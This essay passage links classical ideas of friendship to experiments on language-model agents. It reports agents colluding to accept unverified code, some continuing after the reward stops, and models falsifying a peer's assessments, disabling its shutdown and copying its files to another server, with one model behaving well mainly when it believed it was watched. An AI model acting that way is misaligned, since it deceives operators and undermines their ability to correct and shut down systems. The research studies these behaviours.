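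On this account, people evolved to feel friendship because it was advantageous, but they don't have to calculate the advantage when they feel it. Someone may sit with a dying friend who can never return the favor, because the feelings that make him do so benefited his ancestors on average. This argument is theoretical, and other theories of friendship could predict many of the same feelings.

### Helping without checking the cost

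In *Cooperate without looking* (2015), Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak offered an explanation that doesn't depend on irreplaceable partners. They asked why people trust those who help without first working out what they will have to give up.

In the model, A decides in each round whether to cooperate with B, and may first look at how much it would gain by refusing. B sees whether A looked and what A did, then decides whether to continue. Suppose cooperation gives each of them 1. If A refuses, B loses 10, while A gets 2 in four rounds out of five and 12 in the rest. If B continues, there is an 80% chance of another round.

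An agent that looks at the temptation before choosing will cooperate when it is 2 and refuse when it is 12, because 12 is more than the agent could expect from all the later rounds. B would then expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 a round, so it does better to leave. An agent that doesn't look can't refuse only when the temptation is high. Refusing would earn it an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4, while cooperating throughout earns 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so it cooperates.

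If B leaves any partner that looks, A has no reason to look even once. Looking would let A take whatever this round offered, but that is worth only 4 on average. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium, and Hoffman and colleagues found that it can also arise through learning or evolution. They suggest that this is why friends don't keep track of favours, as Cicero advised.

The agent in this model ignores how much it would lose by helping in any single round, but its cooperation still depends on the average loss. If the chance of another round fell from 80% to 70%, steady cooperation would be worth only 3.3, and A would do better to refuse without looking. The equilibrium also requires B to see whether A looked, which is easier when a friend hesitates and asks questions than when he calculates in private.

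An agent that has got used to not checking whether a partnership is still worthwhile might keep cooperating for a while after it stops being so. The agent would have failed to notice that the benefit had ended, rather than decided to continue without it.

### Loyal friends as accomplices

Aristotle says that friends who are good people do not ask each other to do anything unworthy, refuse if asked, and restrain each other from doing wrong. If he is also right that their friendships last longest, the most durable friendships cannot be used to wrong outsiders. Colluders would have to rely on friendships of utility, which end when they stop being profitable.

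Cicero turns this into a rule that friends should neither ask for dishonourable things nor do them, and tells a story about a man who broke it. After the Senate's supporters killed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC, Gracchus's follower Blossius came to Laelius to ask for leniency, pleading that he had admired Gracchus so much that he thought it his duty to do whatever Gracchus wanted. Laelius asked whether he would have burned down the Capitol. Blossius said that Gracchus would never have asked for that, but that he would have obeyed if he had.

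The story is a problem for Aristotle's claim that bad people have no stability as friends, because a person can be steady in his attachments without being good. Gracchus was dead and could do nothing more for Blossius, but Blossius still defended his loyalty to Gracchus when speaking to a man who had power over his life. Cicero was hostile to Gracchus and may have made Blossius sound worse than he was. Even so, this kind of loyalty is familiar, and it fits neither of Aristotle's categories well because it doesn't depend on profit and would extend to committing a crime.

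The other explanations of lasting bonds also apply to people who do wrong together. Patient thieves can cooperate for as long as stealing is profitable, and they can grow fond of one another through familiarity, whatever they do together. A skilled safe-breaker is hard to replace, as a good friend is, which gives his partners a reason to keep him.

Aristotle's distinction between friendships of utility and of virtue still matters to people who want to collude, because proposing a crime to a friend reveals which kind of friendship it is and may end it. Cicero lists such requests among the common causes of broken friendships, since the person who asked accuses the one who refused of disloyalty. He also urges good people who have fallen into bad company not to feel bound to friends who harm the state.

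A group that wants to wrong outsiders therefore needs members who help one another without weighing what they might lose, and who also ignore the harm to everyone else. Hoffman and colleagues explain why people reward partners who help without weighing their own losses. Aristotle's good friend also helps this way, but he always considers what he is being asked to do.

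## AI agents that keep colluding after the reward stops

Aristotle expected a friendship of utility to end when the friends stopped being useful to each other. This is hard to test on people, because nobody can remove a friendship's benefit and leave everything else unchanged. Cahyono came close to doing so with AI agents. He let pairs of language models collude for a reward, saved their full memory, and restarted them from that point without the reward.

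He took the game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and Yang. As in the checking game described earlier, the rule requires both agents to reject each other's work, but the reward of 10 points for each correct verdict usually favours accepting it. In this version, each agent tests a short piece of code for bugs and then sends the other agent two messages of at most 200 characters each. The rule demands complete logs, which never fit because they are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long.

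An episode is collusive if both agents accept. Afterwards each agent learns what it earned and whether the verdicts were right, and writes a private note about the episode. Each agent keeps the whole history in memory.

### The same pair with and without the reward

Cahyono treated collusion as established once a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes. This took about three episodes on average with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, six with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and seven with Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For each model, he saved the histories of 15 pairs at that point. He then resumed each history many times, changing one thing each time, such as the reward or one agent's memory. All versions of a pair share the same past, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change. The experiment consisted of 1,325 runs, most about five episodes long.

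He also ran 15 pairs of each model that never received a reward, and none of them colluded in 150 episodes per model. Agents therefore follow the rule when they have never been rewarded for breaking it, so any collusion after the reward stops must come from the pair's past. The table shows the share of episodes that were collusive after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
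| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward without telling the agents made almost no difference, but they may have assumed that it was still running. In the next version, every episode opened with a notice that rewards had stopped and that the rule had not changed. DeepSeek and Gemini pairs behaved almost exactly as before. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 56%, but the notice lowered it in only 8 of the 15 histories, which could be chance. When Cahyono also deleted the instruction to maximize reward, the rate was 59%.

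Nine of the pairs, five with Gemini and four with DeepSeek, had begun colluding by agreeing in their messages to accept each other's work. All nine colluded in every episode after the notice, even though the reward had ended.

After the reward stopped, the agents earned nothing whether they accepted or rejected. They no longer benefited from colluding, but continuing didn't lose them any points, so the rule was their only reason to stop.

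### Penalties and explanations

In the two versions with a penalty, the reward continued, but an agent lost 10 points each time it accepted work without the complete log. If the work is correct 87% of the time, as assumed before, the average payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first.

| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice accepts** | 7.4, 7.4 | 0, 10 |
| **Alice rejects** | 10, 0 | 2.6, 2.6 |

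This is a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty gave each agent a reason to reject, but the pair still earned more by colluding than by following the rule, and would have unless the penalty exceeded 14.8 points. By the grim-trigger formula, self-interested agents could keep colluding at any δ of at least 0.35. Collusion that survives a 10-point penalty is therefore weak evidence that the agents were ignoring their incentives.

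The audit message is better evidence because it told an agent that its acceptance had broken the rule but left the payoffs unchanged. GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate still fell from 66% to 19%. These figures imply that 11 of its 15 pairs colluded in one episode and none colluded in two. An agent received the message only after accepting, so that one episode was probably the first, before either agent had read it. For this model, a reminder of the rule mattered more than losing points. The message had much less effect on DeepSeek and Gemini.

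Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had more success with enforced rules, but their rules applied from the first round and carried penalties of up to a firm's whole profit. Cahyono did not test a penalty that large, or a penalty combined with the end of the reward, so it is unclear how much these agents would give up to keep colluding.

### A new partner

An operator who discovers collusion might replace one of the agents. Cahyono tested this by erasing one agent's memory and leaving its partner's intact. After the reward stopped, the partner still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The agent with the erased memory never accepted any, so no pair colluded.

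The remaining agents do not seem to have been loyal to their old partners. In one version, a notice told GPT-6-Luna's remaining agents that a new agent with no memory of the earlier episodes had replaced their partner. They accepted just as often as without the notice, and none of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned the replacement.

A tit-for-tat player would have stopped accepting its partner's work once the partner rejected its work. But the remaining agent may not have known that the newcomer was rejecting its work, because agents stopped receiving reports on verdicts when the reward ended. The newcomer did have some influence, since agents had accepted more often with their original partners, 88% of the time for GPT-6-Luna and 100% for Gemini.

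When the reward continued, the newcomer rejected at first and then learned to accept. The table shows how often a pair colluded at least twice within five episodes of the replacement.

| Pair | One colluder kept | Both agents new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Two different models | 69 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

Collusion requires both agents to accept, so replacing one of two newcomers with a colluder can make collusion more common even if the colluder doesn't persuade the other agent. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted 40% of the time beside a colluder and 31% beside another newcomer, a difference that could be chance. The colluders accepted 75% of the time. If the agents chose independently at these rates, both would accept in about 10% of episodes with two newcomers and 30% with a colluder and a newcomer. The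 actual figures were 12% and 33%.

Collusion returned even after a different company's model joined. DeepSeek newcomers started colluding quickly, while pairs of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were the slowest to do so.

### What the agents remembered

Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in all 45 histories. Cahyono also erased one part of the record at a time after stopping the reward without notice.

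| Erased from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |

The models seem to rely on different parts of their memory to keep colluding, and losing any one part did not affect DeepSeek's collusion. The five Gemini pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of episodes after losing their messages, compared with 22% for the other ten Gemini pairs. Cahyono suggests the agreement also appeared elsewhere in memory, such as in the agents' reasons for their verdicts. An operator who deletes only the messages could therefore leave an agreement in place.

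A smaller test, with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, limited how far back the agents could remember. Pairs with their full history colluded in 72% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and 72% of the next five. Pairs that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the next five, while pairs that remembered only the last two stopped colluding immediately.

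If each act of collusion had made the next one more likely, the unrewarded episodes should have kept the habit going after the rewarded ones had dropped out of memory. They did not, and the habit lasted only while the agents remembered the time when accepting was rewarded.

### A habit or a lesson

Cahyono proposes that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and that they kept relearning this from their own record. After the notice, one DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It had apparently come to believe that the rule required it to accept. If other agents thought the same, the notice that the rule had not changed may have encouraged them to continue.

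Agents with a record of rejecting work did not go on rejecting it, which counts against the simpler explanation that language models repeat whatever they did before. Cahyono cut each history just before the pair first colluded, when its record was mostly rejections, and announced a new rule that allowed verdicts based on summaries. In the first episode, 88 of the 90 verdicts were acceptances, much as with fresh agents.

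This control rules out blind repetition better for some models than for others. The Gemini pairs had made an average of 8.3 rejections before the cut, but the DeepSeek pairs had made only 2.1, which is hardly enough to form a habit. The new rule also gave the agents a clear reason to change, whereas when they were notified about the reward, they were told that the rule was the same. They may still tend to repeat themselves when they have no clear reason to change.

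Removing the original cause of the collusion worked immediately, and nobody had to detect the collusion first. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in one agent's code for three episodes. Partners that had been colluding accepted the faulty code in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with erased memories never accepted it. He acknowledges that the cause may be hard to find in practice. In this experiment, he already knew that the game made the rule impossible to follow.

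Further tests with ten GPT-6-Luna pairs suggest that the agents had little loyalty to each other. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the agent answered no. The colluding agents truthfully answered no all 60 times, even though they had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work in these episodes. In another test, one agent admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked its partner to accept it anyway, in return for accepting the partner's work earlier. Colluding partners accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 such cases.

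### How far the result extends

All the main results come from one game and one kind of task, testing code. When Cahyono had GPT-6-Luna agents answer questions from a database instead, five pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when the end was announced. So even with the same model, whether collusion outlasts an announced end to the reward may depend on the task.

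The study included only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer might have stopped more readily. The agents remembered every word of their past, and a system that keeps only summaries might behave differently. The follow-up lasted only five episodes for most pairs and ten for a few, so nobody knows whether the collusion would eventually have faded.

Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in two kinds of market, but neither gave a usable test. In the first, two GPT-6-Luna sellers competed on price, and they colluded in three of five markets. After he replaced one seller, prices were in the range he counted as collusive in only 9 of 30 periods. The new sellers had opened with prices above that range and above the monopoly level, so replacing a colluder did not restore competition.

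In the other market, an auction with five buyers and five sellers, the price stayed the same for ten rounds whatever the experimenter changed. It stayed the same even after he erased the sellers' memories, because they could read past prices in the public record and copied them. Erasing an agent's memory may have little effect if the agent can still look up its past actions.

### Pricing programs with a new rival

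Collusion between Q-learning programs, which learn their prices by trial and error, depends heavily on the partner they trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained many pairs of these programs in a simulated market with two sellers. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the most the two could earn together, the trained pairs reached between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers then matched each program with one from another pair, which had trained in an identical market with different random numbers. Profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there.

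The programs had learned to punish price cuts, but each pair did so differently. Eschenbaum and colleagues give an example of two pairs that settled on the same high price but responded differently when one seller forced the price down. A program from one pair therefore responded wrongly to the moves of a program from the other, and the two did not return to the high price. When the new rival also had different costs, collusion fell by 72% on average.

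If the programs kept learning, they could restore much of the collusion, but only after many rounds. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, so a firm could lose money for a long time before its program adapted to a new rival.

Simpler strategies worked better with new partners. When Eschenbaum and colleagues gave each program only its own last price, collusion survived a change of partner in some markets. This may help explain Cahyono's result, since accepting a summary is also a very simple strategy and works with any partner.

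The two experiments used different games, so it is too early to conclude that language models collude more persistently than Q-learners. In a pricing game, a high price is profitable only if the rival also charges one. In the checking game, accepting earns more whatever the partner does, so an agent doesn't need to adapt to a particular partner. A fair comparison would put both kinds of agent in the same game, which the failed market tests might have allowed.

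Collusion between Q-learners can also last a long time without memory. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that in a class of pricing games, Q-learners that remember no earlier rounds should eventually reach a Nash equilibrium if they keep experimenting. But the time this takes grows extremely fast as the Q-learners give more weight to the future, so an observer could easily mistake slow learning for a stable cartel.

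### Models that protect other models

The agents in the checking game had once been rewarded for colluding. But in 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that language models would break their instructions to help another model without being offered a reward.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes an experiment set in a fictional company. One model had to assess the work of another, which the researchers called its peer, or manage the files that contained the peer. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the peer down. Its instructions did not ask it to prevent this, but it could read about its past dealings with the peer. The researchers tested seven models from six companies, and all seven sometimes protected the peer by giving it better marks than it deserved, disabling the shutdown or copying its files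 to another server.

In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. All seven models protected even peers that had been uncooperative, though less often.

The peer had no obvious way to repay the favour, so ordinary self-interest explains little of this behaviour. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. The possibilities it considered include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. The researchers suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like solidarity among AIs (Fortune, 2026).

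Critics proposed simpler explanations. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios (*When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026) that he would expect models trained on human writing to be protective, because humans are protective by default. Others argued that the models may have recognized that the test was artificial, or that the researchers were describing odd behaviour in human terms. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" was a name for the outcome and did not imply that a model wanted to save its peer.

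The researchers also ran the task in software that companies use for real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the peer's files. The behaviour is therefore less likely to depend on special test software, but the company and the threatened shutdown were invented.

### A second look at the rates

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and kind of peer. It confirmed that models protected their peers and mostly protected trusted ones more. The size of the effect was less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged set-up, their results also differed from the published ones. The 99.7% may therefore describe a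 version of Gemini 3 Flash that Google has since changed.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. This suggests that the models were not protecting the peer specifically out of loyalty to other AIs. The result fits better with imitation of human kindness, or with a general reluctance to harm anyone the model has to judge.

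The models may have understood their instructions and protected their peers anyway. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, protected a peer, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. The DeepSeek agent in the checking game, by contrast, seemed to think it was following the rule. But another language model classified Kimi K2.5's reasoning, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

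### Neither useful friends nor good ones

Most of the checking agents kept helping each other after the reward ended, although Aristotle's account of friendships of utility would lead us to expect them to stop. They are hardly an exception to his rule, because there is no sign that they were friends in any of his senses. They treated a stranger much as they had treated their old partner, and they would not lie to spare a partner a small penalty. The Epicureans thought that familiarity could make people love a useful friend for his own sake, but these agents had become familiar with a way of working rather than with each other.

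The models that protected their peers look more like friends, because they did more for peers that had treated them well. This resembles the goodwill that Cooper found in Aristotle, which is based on past service rather than future benefit. But a record of cooperation is weak evidence of a peer's character, and the models also protected peers with bad records. In any case, Aristotle's good friends would not have falsified an assessment for each other.

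GPT-6-Luna's agents told an auditor the truth even though their partners would lose 10 points, while the models in the other study gave false marks to save a peer from being shut down. The experiments used different models, so the contrast may mean little. But we would expect this difference if the models that protected a peer were reluctant to cause serious harm, since being shut down is far worse than losing 10 points.

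How to end such cooperation depends on whether it is a habit or a trained disposition. Erasing agents' memories removes a habit they picked up while working together. But the protective models had never worked with their peers, and had only read an account of their supposed past together. Erasing that account might make them less protective, but they would probably still protect a peer they knew nothing about.

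Further training may not remove such a disposition either. *Peer preservation in LLMs* measured four kinds of protective misconduct in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. The four rates added up to about 16%, 18% and 15%. Between the first stage and the last, the model copied its peer's files less often, but it more often limited its good behavior to times when it believed someone was watching.
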